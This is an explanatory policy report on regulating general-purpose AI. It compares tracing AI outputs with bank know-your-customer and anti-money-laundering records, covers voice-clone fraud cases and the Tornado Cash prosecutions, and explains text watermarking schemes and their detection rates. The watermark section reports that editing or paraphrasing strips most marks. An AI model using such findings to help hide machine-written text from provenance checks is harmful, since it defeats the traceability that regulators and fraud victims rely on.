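# Regulating general-purpose AI when there is no transaction to inspect: tracing outputs and capabilities, and assigning responsibility

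## What a regulator sees in a transaction, an output and a capability

A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of distinct tasks, such as drafting a letter, imitating a voice or searching a program for security holes, and companies can build it into many different products. Governments have begun to write rules for these models, often without the records that regulators elsewhere rely on. Much regulation works by watching transactions, which are exchanges between parties that someone records at a given time. The recorder is usually an intermediary that can make the parties identify themselves. Banks do this for payments because the law requires them to check who their customers are. A paragraph or a voice clip that a model generates often leaves no such record, and an unused capability leaves none.

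Regulators therefore have to find out where the content or capability came from and decide who is responsible for it. People often treat these as one problem, which causes most of the confusion about regulating general-purpose AI.

### How a model turns a prompt into an output

A model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. An algorithm, rather than a developer, sets these numbers by adjusting them whenever the model gets a training example wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the main stages of training. In pre-training, the model goes through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with narrower datasets and feedback on its answers. The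 usual measure of training is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

When someone types a prompt into a trained language model, software cuts the text into short fragments, and the model uses its weights to calculate how probable each possible next fragment is. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Image and speech generators differ in the details, but they also use their weights to calculate an output from an input.

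No step in that procedure attaches a name to the output. The company running the model may keep a log of the exchange, but when a user copies a paragraph into an email, the reader receives only the paragraph.

Most people use a system, meaning one or more models plus the software around them. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. A system is called an AI agent when its software lets a model plan, browse, send messages or buy things with limited human direction.

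### Who stands along the chain

The developer trains the model. A downstream modifier alters a model that another body made, for instance by training it further on X-ray images. An integrator builds the model into a product. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the product in its own activity, and a user is whoever types or speaks to it. One company can hold several of these roles, as OpenAI does when it trains GPT-5 and also runs ChatGPT. EU law adds the term provider for a body that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, a person who uses an AI system in a personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer, so many ordinary users hold none of the roles that carry duties under the Act.

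Real AI supply chains branch. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) gives the example of a company that makes a tool for spotting signs of cancer in lung X-rays. The company buys a voice recognition model from another firm so that doctors can dictate comments into the report, then sells the finished tool to hospitals. A mistake in a report may come from the image model, the voice model, the way the company joined them, or the way the hospital used the result. British regulators for medicines, data protection and care quality each have an interest in some part of this chain.

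How much anyone can observe along the chain depends heavily on how the developer releases the model. Küspert, Moës and Dunlop (2023), in *The value chain of general-purpose AI*, compared the two main routes. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let other companies send requests through an application programming interface (API). Every input and output passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can log requests, look for patterns of misuse and cut customers off. Or it can release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run. The download is then the only contact between the developer and the user, and the developer has no control over use afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that nobody can recall such a model, that users can remove its safeguards more easily, and that misuse outside monitored environments is harder to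 trace.

### Three cases

A bank transfer of 12,000 dollars is a transaction, an AI-generated voice message that a criminal uses in a fraud is an output, and a model's ability to find flaws in software is a capability.

| | Bank transfer of $12,000 | Generated voice message in a fraud | Ability to find software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named parties | Sender and recipient, both account holders | The victim; the caller and the maker of the audio are unknown | A known developer, perhaps, but no other party |
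| Moment in time | When the bank books the payment | The call has a time; the making of the audio may have happened days before | None; the ability grows during training and can change afterwards |
| Record | Entries at the banks | A log at the voice service, if the criminal used one that keeps logs | Test results, if somebody ran tests |
| Intermediary | The banks | The phone company carries the call but does not make the voice | The host, if the model runs on its servers; otherwise none |
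| Fixed purpose | Moves a set sum to a set account | This clip deceives; the tool that made it also has honest uses | None; defenders and attackers run the same search |

The transfer gives an investigator two names and a date to start from, even though a sender can lie about what the money is for and an account holder can secretly act for somebody else.

*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports a case similar to the voice message. In May, a man called Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, from an unknown number. He said that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, and played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. Del Mastro followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several locations. Her daughter had been at work all day. In July, Del Mastro testified at the Senate Special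 Committee on Aging's hearing *The AI Deception Machine* (2026).

The money left a trail at every place from which Del Mastro wired it, but the cloned voice left very little. Unless the cloning tool marks its output, the police cannot tell from the clip which tool produced it or who typed in the words. The 2024 fraud against the engineering firm Arup was similar. Criminals used deepfakes, which are realistic forgeries made with AI, to pose as the chief financial officer and other colleagues on a video call, and an employee in Hong Kong paid out about 25.6 million dollars. *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro* (Ferraro, 2026) puts the number of payments at fifteen. Investigators could count the payments because banks had recorded each one, but nobody keeps a comparable record of generated faces.

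A model may be able to find software flaws without there being any event for a regulator to inspect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The agent's model had that ability, at least in part, before the competition began. The same ability can help a company repair its own program or help a criminal break into it. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*, this makes it difficult to restrict harmful uses without also slowing defensive work. A regulator who waits for a transaction to inspect will probably see nothing until somebody has carried out an attack.

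The contrast in the table is one of degree, though. A company that sells access to a hosted model has an account for each customer, a time for each request and often a bill, which together look much like a transaction. But it can't see what the customer does with the answer. For open-weight models, the company doesn't have the account, request time or bill either.

EU product law assumes that a product has an intended purpose. While the AI Act was still under negotiation, Küspert and colleagues pointed out that general-purpose models have "underdetermined purposes" by definition, which they saw as a problem for legislators in particular. The current Act keeps the concept of intended purpose for AI systems and defines it as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. It defines general-purpose models separately, by how many distinct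 tasks they can competently perform.

### Which model, which person, whose ability

Attribution means establishing which model, service, person or contributor an output or capability came from. This is a question of fact, and for generated content it involves three questions, each requiring different kinds of evidence.

To find out which model produced an output, a regulator has to rely on the content itself, marks that a company put into it, or a company's logs. Sometimes it is unclear whether any model was involved. Arshad cites a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance in which 12% of the reported scams involved AI or a deepfake, and notes that the true share may be higher because victims do not always realise that a voice was artificial.

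The person who caused the harm in the Del Mastro case could be the man on the phone, an accomplice who prepared the audio, or whoever organised the scheme. The police might catch any of them by tracing the money, without ever learning which model made the voice. Conversely, a hidden mark in a clip might identify the cloning service but not the customer.

When regulators examine a capability, they look at the people who made such clips easy to produce rather than at a particular clip. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested six voice-cloning products in 2025. Arshad reports that four of them let researchers clone a voice from publicly available audio, and the only check on consent was a box in which the user claimed the legal right to do so. The other two companies had taken steps to make cloning without consent harder. Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional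 scrutiny* describes a Senate inquiry into capabilities of this kind. Senator Maggie Hassan asked voice-cloning companies whether they require live audio for verification and how they determine that a submitted recording is genuine. The companies can answer without anybody knowing which tool was used in a given fraud.

The supplier of a capability is harder to identify, because several parties may have contributed to it. Developers can train a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", a method called distillation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who did this with as few as 1,000 examples. If the student is good at finding software flaws, some of the credit or blame belongs to the teacher's developer, which may never have dealt with the student's developer. Someone who adds tools and planning software to a finished model may also turn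 a modest ability into a useful one.

### Why the answers do not settle responsibility

Responsibility is a legal duty to prevent, report or pay for something, and the law may place it on someone other than the direct cause. Suppose the police in the Del Mastro case knew the tool, the caller and the company that had trained the model. That would not settle whether the company should have demanded proof of consent, whether the firm that handled the wire transfers should have stopped them, or which of these parties, if any, should cover the 5,400-dollar loss. The answers depend on who could have prevented the loss, what prevention would have cost, and whom a court can reach, which may not include the caller, the obvious culprit.

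There is disagreement about where along the chain duties should fall. Brown argues that companies selling directly to customers, some of them small businesses, may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk in a model they did not build, which favours placing duties further up the chain. But a developer cannot know the circumstances of each hospital or bank that uses its model, and the British approach Brown describes relies on sector regulators because officials judged them best placed to understand the context. Both arguments are about who is able to act, and neither depends on having traced a particular output.

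Legislators can therefore assign responsibility by tying duties to roles or kinds of product, without answering the attribution questions. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models, EU law requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, whatever the model later produces. The Commission's *AI Act* page lists a ban, from December 2026, on AI systems that generate sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. An authority can act against such a system without finding the person who generated each image.

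Other rules make only one of the questions unnecessary. Ferraro told the Senate committee that the United States has no national law on deepfakes and that regulators rely on existing law, on the principle that "if it is illegal without AI, it is illegal with AI." A 2024 federal rule against impersonating a business or government body works this way, so officials need to find the impersonator but not to know which model, if any, generated the voice. Attribution matters most where the state wants to punish a particular person or a victim wants compensation from a particular company. It matters much less where the law requires a company to do something before any harm occurs.

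### The categories that laws use

If duties attach to roles and kinds of product, much depends on how the law describes the product. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, is seldom a legal category. Section 1535 of the American defence act for 2026 set up a committee of senior defence officials to plan for advanced systems such as AGI, but, as Lawfare noted, it doesn't define the term. The section also applies primarily to the government rather than private companies, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation. The term "superintelligence" appears in a ban that two progressive members of Congress proposed in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).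 The three bills in Congress that Hashim, Irwin and Ford regard as the serious ones in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) deal with "frontier" or "advanced" AI, roughly the most capable models of the day.

The AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by use. It bans some practices outright and treats others, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people for credit, as high-risk. It has separate rules for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. AI agents have no separate category, and the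 Commission considers the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model sufficient to cover them.

Legislators probably prefer these categories because officials can look at what a product is for and a developer can count the operations in a training run, whereas nobody has an agreed test for whether a model matches people across most intellectual work. But the count is only a proxy for what a model can do. The Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as a systemic risk, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model does not belong in that category. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, which a count of training operations leaves out.

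## How financial rules identify the parties to a transaction

A bank transfer carries the names of both parties because governments have required banks to collect them for about fifty years. In the United States, the main statute is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, writes most of the detailed rules. Among these, know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to verify who their customers are and watch for suspicious activity.

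Suppose the 12,000-dollar transfer from the previous section is a payment from a small tile importer in Ohio to a manufacturer in Portugal. The records that identify the importer start long before it sends the payment.

### Opening the account

When the importer opened its account, the bank had to collect its name, address and taxpayer number. An individual customer must also give a date of birth. The bank must then check enough of this information to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is, using documents or an outside database. It keeps the identifying data for five years after the account closes.

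A bank can't learn much from a company's name, because anyone can set up a company and companies can own each other. Banks therefore also have to identify the beneficial owners, the people who really own or control the customer. The American rule covers everyone who holds at least 25% of the company, plus one person who runs it. If two sisters each own half of the tile business, the bank records both. It has to verify the sisters' identities, but it can take the company's word that they are the owners unless it knows of a reason for doubt.

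Until FinCEN relaxed the rule in February, a bank had to repeat the ownership check each time a company opened another account (K&L Gates, *FinCEN Relaxes the Requirements to Identify the Beneficial Owners*). A bank must still do the check when a company opens its first account, when the bank later learns something that casts doubt on the old information, and when the bank's own risk procedures require it (Independent Banker, *FinCEN relaxes certain beneficial owner requirements*, 2026). In November, FinCEN proposed writing this relief into the permanent rule (Newsroom America, *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements*, 2026). The saving could be large, since FinCEN estimates that companies open about 5.46 million accounts a year (cited in Gayed, *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times*, 2026).

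### Sending the money

The importer now tells its bank to pay the manufacturer. The bank debits the account and sends a payment message to the manufacturer's bank, often through a third bank where both banks hold accounts. A regulation known as the travel rule requires identifying information to move with the money. For transfers of $3,000 or more, the American version requires the sender's name, address and account number, the amount, the date, the recipient's bank, and any details the sender supplied about the recipient. A bank in the middle must pass this information on. When the Portuguese bank credits the manufacturer, each bank in the chain has a dated record of the payment, and the banks at the two ends know their own customers.

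The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard for these messages. FATF (2025) revised it so that person-to-person payments across borders above 1,000 dollars or euros carry a standard set of data: name, address and date of birth. The revision also specifies that the payment chain begins with the institution that takes the customer's instruction. Payment apps and other new firms now do parts of the job that a single bank used to do, so an investigator has to know which institution holds the customer's details. Card purchases remain exempt from the full requirements. For cash withdrawals abroad, CGAP's *FATF's Revised Travel Rule* reports that the card number must accompany the transaction, and that the foreign institution can ask for the cardholder's name and should get it within three business days. The recipient's bank is also supposed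 to use the information it receives to detect misdirected payments, including those caused by fraud.

FATF's revised standards do not bind a bank until its own country adopts them, according to Mayer Brown's *FATF Revises AML Standards For Certain Funds Transfers* (2025), and countries have until the end of 2030 to do so. FATF was still consulting on guidance this June, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF consults on guidance to increase payment transparency* (2026). The United States has dropped plans to go further. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports that on 9 November the two agencies, FinCEN and the Fed, withdrew a proposal to lower the record-keeping threshold for some cross-border transfers to 250 dollars, and that FinCEN separately dropped its proposal to lower the travel-rule threshold. Both thresholds stay at 3,000 dollars.

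A 2,000-dollar wire abroad is thus above the international threshold and below the American one. Deborah Del Mastro, the victim of the cloned-voice fraud, wired the 5,400 dollars from several locations. If each wire was under 3,000 dollars, the American travel rule applied to none of them. The money-transfer shops would still have had their own records, but the case shows how easily a criminal can instruct a victim to stay under a fixed threshold.

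### Telling the government

So far the records sit with the banks. Two kinds of report put some of them in front of the government without anyone asking.

A bank files a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than 10,000 dollars in cash in one day. The importer's wire involves no cash, so it triggers no report. If one of the sisters had first deposited 12,000 dollars in cash, the bank would have reported the deposit and who made it. Two cash deposits of 6,000 dollars on the same day count as one. Spreading them over two days to avoid the report is a crime, even if the money was obtained legally. FinCEN can also lower the threshold for particular places. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) describes an order that requires certain money businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of 1,000 dollars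 or more.

Suspicious activity reports depend on judgement instead. A bank must file one when it knows or suspects that a transaction of 5,000 dollars or more involves criminal money, is designed to evade the rules, or makes no sense for that customer. It normally has 30 days after spotting the problem, and it must not tell the customer. The tile importer's payment would look ordinary if the company bought from Portugal every month, but suspicious if it had imported nothing for a year and then received 12,000 dollars from a stranger an hour before sending it abroad. Software picks out such patterns, and employees decide which to report. An April 2026 proposal, summarised in Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Proposed Rule Revising the AML Program Requirements for Financial Institutions*, would have banks focus more of this attention on higher-risk customers.

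According to FinCEN, American institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and 20.8 million cash reports in fiscal year 2023. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports dates from the 1970s, so because of inflation the rule now covers many transactions that its designers would have ignored. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is considering higher thresholds and may take into account how long a bank has known a customer.

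### Why banks can do this

The system depends on having institutions to regulate. According to FinCEN figures cited by Gayed, the ownership rule covers 14,554 institutions, including 8,988 banks. Each has a licence, an address and a supervisor, and together they handle payments between millions of people.

Money is also countable. A legislator can write "3,000 dollars" into a rule and a computer can apply it. Nobody has a comparable unit for generated text, where a single sentence may do more damage than a long report. Proposals to make cloud companies identify customers who rent computing power are attractive partly because computing power can be counted. A payment also has to arrive somewhere, so a criminal who uses a false name at one end still needs an account, a shop counter or an accomplice at the other end to collect the money, whereas a cloned voice takes effect as soon as the victim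 hears it.

Banks would probably do little of this checking voluntarily, since questions annoy customers and some of the most profitable customers are criminals. The law therefore punishes intermediaries that fail to do it. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about 3 billion dollars. The Justice Department found that the bank's automated monitoring had left out 92% of its transaction volume over six years. One man had moved more than 470 million dollars through the bank, much of it in cash, and had bribed employees with gift cards. TD filed cash reports on many of his deposits, but more than 500 of those reports didn't name him as the person making the deposit. The penalty was for the bank's own failures, so prosecutors didn't have to trace every dollar to a particular crime. Holding an intermediary responsible without full attribution is the feature of financial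 regulation that AI regulators have most reason to copy.

### Companies that hide their owners

A shell company has a name and a bank account but no real business. If the tile importer were a shell company, the bank might hold genuine identity documents for two sisters who own it only on paper and are paid to sign whatever the real owner sends them.

For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how easy it is to get an anonymous company. They posed as consultants and emailed thousands of firms around the world that set up companies for clients, asking for one that would keep their identity private. International standards already required these firms to ask for proper identification. Nearly half of the firms that replied didn't, and 22% asked for no identity document at all.

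Congress tried to close the gap with the Corporate Transparency Act, which took effect in January 2024 and required most small companies to report their owners to FinCEN. Banks and investigators could then have checked a company's account of its ownership against a government register. On 11 August 2026, however, FinCEN permanently exempted American companies and American owners, and announced that it would delete the information they had already filed. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* notes that only certain foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report. In October the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to the Act itself, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*. The Act still stands but covers few companies, so the bank's own questions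 are again the main check on who owns an American firm.

### Wallets without a bank

Cryptocurrency lets people pay each other without the intermediaries that shell companies mislead. A self-held wallet is software that stores the secret key to a person's coins, so the owner can send them without a company's permission. The payment goes onto a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Anyone can see the amount, the time and the two addresses, which is more than the public learns about a bank transfer. But an address is a string of characters, and no one has had to verify whose it is.

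Investigators usually wait until the coins reach an exchange, an intermediary that converts them into ordinary money and has to identify its customers. In 2020 FinCEN proposed to strengthen this check with record-keeping, verification and reporting duties for certain transactions with self-held wallets. It later proposed a special measure against mixers, services that blend many people's coins so that observers can't match those going in with those coming out. FinCEN (2026) withdrew both proposals on 5 October, citing the administration's deregulatory agenda. According to Pape (2026), the mixer rule was meant to help fight ransomware.

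Some financial services run without a company at any stage. In decentralised finance, programs on a blockchain (smart contracts) lend, exchange or move coins automatically, and anonymous token holders may govern them by voting in a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). Volovelsky and Shlomo Agon, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations and the Anti-Money Laundering Challenge*, count about fifty thousand DAOs with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. They argue that money-laundering law assumes a central intermediary and an identifiable counterpart who can be made to comply, and that a DAO may have neither. They propose identity checks that grow stricter in tiers, and assigning responsibility according to the functions people actually perform. Assigning responsibility this way seems right to me in principle, but a court would still have to decide which functions make someone responsible.

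### Tornado Cash and the toolmaker

American courts have spent four years on that question in the case of Tornado Cash, a mixer on the Ethereum blockchain. A user deposits a fixed amount into a shared pool and keeps a secret code. Later the user withdraws the same amount to a new address by proving mathematically that the code belongs to an earlier deposit, without revealing which one. The more people use the pool, the harder it is to match a withdrawal to a deposit. In 2020 the developers gave up the power to change the central contracts, which have run without an operator since.

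In August 2022 the Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, making it illegal for Americans to use. Six users sued, and a federal appeals court ruled for them in November 2024. It held that sanctions law lets the government block a foreigner's property, and that contracts nobody can own, alter or keep others from using aren't property. The Treasury removed the listing on 21 March 2025 (Stone, 2026, *Is Tornado Cash Legal in the US Now?*). Using the software is no longer a sanctions offence in itself, though laundering money through it is still a crime.

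In the criminal case, prosecutors charged Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's founders, in 2023. His lawyers argued that he never held users' money and couldn't stop anyone from using the contracts. Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the case, ruling that a business can be a money transmitter without controlling the funds. Prosecutors pointed to what Storm did control, including the website most people used to reach the contracts, and to his knowledge that hackers were among the users. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to operate a money transmitting business. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said in *Tornado Cash Founder Roman Storm Knowingly Operated a Money Transmitting Business* that the business "moved more than $1 billion in dirty money."

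The jury in Roman Storm's trial couldn't agree on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to evade sanctions. These include the allegation that Storm knowingly helped conceal hundreds of millions of dollars from a hack linked to North Korea's Lazarus Group, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*. Prosecutors asked for a second trial in March 2026. Less than a week earlier, the Treasury had acknowledged that mixers can serve "legitimate financial privacy purposes," according to DL News' *Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm faces retrial*.

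At an April hearing on Storm's request for an acquittal, one prosecutor implied that anybody whose funds had mixed with criminal funds might also be liable. Amanda Tuminelli, head of the advocacy group DeFi Education Fund, replied that the government was confusing different technologies and misdescribing what a website's interface does. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports both remarks. The judge had not ruled when she moved the retrial to 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). A Dutch court convicted another developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison; he appealed.

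Courts have had less difficulty where a person runs the service. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, the operator of an older mixer called Bitcoin Fog. The dispute was over whether Sterlingov ran the service, so the court did not have to decide whether an operator is a party. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the judges found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough.

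The Tornado Cash cases have not settled whether a toolmaker is a party to the transactions made with the tool. The contracts have no owner whom the Treasury can sanction, and Storm, who helped to build them and ran a business around them, has one conviction, which the judge may still overturn. Neither result applies directly to AI, because one depended on the meaning of "property" and the other on a statute about money transmission. But the contracts are a useful comparison for open-weight models, which nobody can recall either. Prosecutors relied on Storm's continuing involvement and his knowledge of particular crimes, and they would have much less to use against a developer who uploads a model's weights and has no further involvement. The conviction hasn't stopped people from using the software either. Last month a thief was moving a stolen $270 million into Tornado Cash, according to Barrington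 (2026), *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash*.

### What the rules stop, and what they cost

Most criminal money gets through without such sophisticated methods. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (2011), in *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows*, estimated that about 1.6 trillion dollars was available for laundering in 2009, and that authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of criminal proceeds passing through the financial system, probably around 0.2%. Europol (2016), in *Does crime still pay?*, gave higher figures for the European Union, where authorities provisionally seized or froze 2.2% of estimated proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and finally confiscated 1.1%. The totals behind these percentages are rough because criminals don't report their income, but they would have to be at least ten times too high for the recovery rates to be good.

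Ronald Pol (2020) gives the harshest assessment in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* He estimated that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost more than a hundred times what authorities recover. I'd put less weight on the cost ratio because it extrapolates from industry surveys. The US Government Accountability Office (2020), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, found more modest burdens at the eleven banks it examined. Compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, 19 banks were aware of follow-up by investigators on only about 4% of their suspicious activity reports.

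Defenders of the rules object that this counts the wrong things. An investigator can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank, and a report that looks useless today may identify an accomplice three years later. In the Government Accountability Office's survey of six federal law enforcement agencies, 72% of the staff who responded had used such reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Confiscation figures also leave out the crimes people never attempt because moving the proceeds would be too risky, and the fees launderers charge those who go ahead. This is a fair objection, and it means nobody knows how much crime the rules prevent. But it doesn't show that the rules intercept much of the money, because investigators can use the reports often and still recover very little of it.

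Confiscation rates stay this low even though most bank payments have a verified customer at each end. That customer may be a front man or a shell company, the money may have crossed several borders before anyone investigates, and police receive far more reports than they have investigators to handle. Someone trying to find the maker of a cloned voice faces the same obstacles and doesn't have an account holder's name to start from.

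## Tracing generated content to the model that made it

Someone who receives a suspicious letter, picture or voice clip may be able to find out which model produced it. The company running the model can make this easier by hiding a signal in the content (a watermark) or attaching a signed record to the file (provenance metadata). Without these, an investigator has only the content itself, and can use a classifier to estimate whether any model made it or a fingerprint to match it to patterns typical of a particular model.

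| Method | What the checker needs | What comes out | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | The content and, usually, the company's secret key | A score for how likely it is that this company's model was involved | The company, which must both add the mark and let people check for it |
| Provenance metadata | The file, with its record intact | A signed list of the tools that made or edited the file | The toolmaker, and every website or app that handles the file afterwards |
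| Classifier | The content | An estimate that a model made some or all of it, usually without naming the model | Nobody |
| Fingerprint | The content, plus samples from each suspected model | The closest match among those models | Nobody, if the public can use the models |

### The green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) proposes the "green list", the easiest text watermark to follow. At each step, a language model scores every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. To add the mark, the software feeds the last few tokens and a secret key into a random number generator, which selects a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ, as the green list for that step. The software then adds a set amount, δ, to every green token's score and picks the next token as usual.

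The bonus makes the model more likely to choose a green token when it has several good ways to continue, but changes almost nothing when only one token fits. The list of green tokens depends on the preceding tokens and changes at every step, so the same words aren't favoured throughout and a reader notices nothing.

The checker doesn't need the model. Anyone with the key can rebuild the green list at each position and count how many tokens are on it. In a text without the mark, each token has a chance γ of being green, so a text of T tokens should contain about γT green ones, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the test, which measures how many standard deviations the actual count, G, lies above the expected one:

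z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step (γ = 0.5) and a 200-token passage (roughly 150 words) contains 130 green tokens. Unmarked text of that length would contain about 100, with a standard deviation of 7.07, so z = 30 / 7.07 = 4.24. About one unmarked passage in 90,000 would score that high by chance. A 25-token passage with the same 65% share of green tokens has a z of only 1.5, and about one unmarked passage in fifteen would score at least that high.

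The short passage scores lower because the surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to T, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. At a 65% share, z equals 0.3 × √T, so a text needs nearly 180 tokens to reach 4. A larger bonus gives strong evidence from fewer tokens. In one setting, Kirchenbauer and colleagues got an average z above 5 from as few as 35 tokens. But a larger bonus also pushes the model towards words it would otherwise have rated lower, which can make the text worse.

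### How SynthID's text mark differs

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Google has used in Gemini since 2024, changes the source of the randomness that settles each choice of token and can leave the model's probabilities unchanged. *MirrorMark* (2026) describes the procedure, which works like a knockout tournament. The software draws candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities, eight if there are three rounds, and a likely token can be drawn several times. The key and the preceding tokens determine a random-looking number for each candidate in each round. The candidates meet in pairs, the higher number wins, and the winner of the final becomes the next token.

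A detector with the key recalculates these numbers for every token in a text. They average about one half in ordinary writing and somewhat more in marked writing. Because the candidates come from the model's own probabilities and the numbers are unrelated to meaning, the mark doesn't change how likely a single response is to contain any given word. However, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) note in *Watermarks Without Verification* that operators can choose a setting that gives up this property for a stronger signal, and that repeated answers to the same prompt become more alike under one fixed key.

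Anthropic adopted a version of the method for its Claude models in August. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares it to a board game in which the players take their rolls from the digits of pi instead of throwing a die. The moves are just as unpredictable to the players, but someone who knows the digits can recognise the game afterwards.

The evidence mostly contradicts users' complaints that the mark would spoil Claude's writing and especially its code. *Watermarking* (2026) reports that Google compared marked and unmarked answers across about 20 million live Gemini responses and found no significant difference in users' ratings. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, Gemma and Llama. On prose, the mark made no more difference than changing the random seed. On programming problems, Llama's success rate fell by about three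 percentage points and Gemma's did not measurably change. Nobody outside Google or Anthropic can run the same comparison on their products, because neither company has released matching answers with and without the mark.

### How often a text mark can be found

Detection is the weaker side of the method. When Nemecek and colleagues set their detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, it caught 39% of marked prose passages of 200 tokens and between 56% and 59% of those of 400 tokens. On code it did little better than guessing. Programs tend to be short and leave the model few free choices, and more than a quarter of the code samples were identical with and without the mark.

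OpenAI reports a higher rate for its own text mark, textGrain. According to company figures in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages with the same 1% target for false alarms, but 17% after a quarter of the words were changed. The 80% and the 39% come from different methods, models and texts, so they don't show that OpenAI's mark is twice as good. The drop after editing matters more, because people who use a chatbot for a letter or an essay often change some of the words.

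Paraphrasing does even more damage. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports a small experiment with an open toolkit's version of SynthID, in which paraphrasing removed the mark from 58 of the 59 texts where the detector had found one. The detector also flagged 10 of 184 human-written texts that had been paraphrased (5.4%). That rate shouldn't be applied to Google's own detector, which works differently. But a company that tunes its detection threshold on one kind of text can't assume that the error rate will hold for another. No company has published how its deployed detector performs across the range of texts people might submit.

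A positive result from Anthropic's detector means only that Claude was probably involved at some point. It doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. If a manufacturer in Portugal writes a letter and has Claude translate it into English, the translation carries the mark because Claude chose every word of it. If Claude only corrects the punctuation, it probably makes too few changes to detect.

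Every company uses its own key, so a checker who doesn't know where a text came from can't tell which company's detector to use. About 190 organisations have signed the EU's code of practice on marking generated content, but Nemecek and colleagues found no detector that covers them all. The EU's requirement for detectors to work together applies only from February 2027, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Until then, somebody has to take the text to one company after another, and most people can't do even that. Anthropic's detector is open to regulators, police, journalists, researchers and some other organisations, but not yet to the public, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. OpenAI is also giving access to researchers first, according to *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which describes text watermarks as "early technologies with significant limitations."

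Providers also differ in whose text they mark. Anthropic marks the text of its current models worldwide. OpenAI's programme covers eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, and business customers elsewhere can opt in through the API (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). If a detector finds no watermark in an American's email, the recipient therefore learns very little about whether ChatGPT wrote it.

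### Marks in pictures and sound

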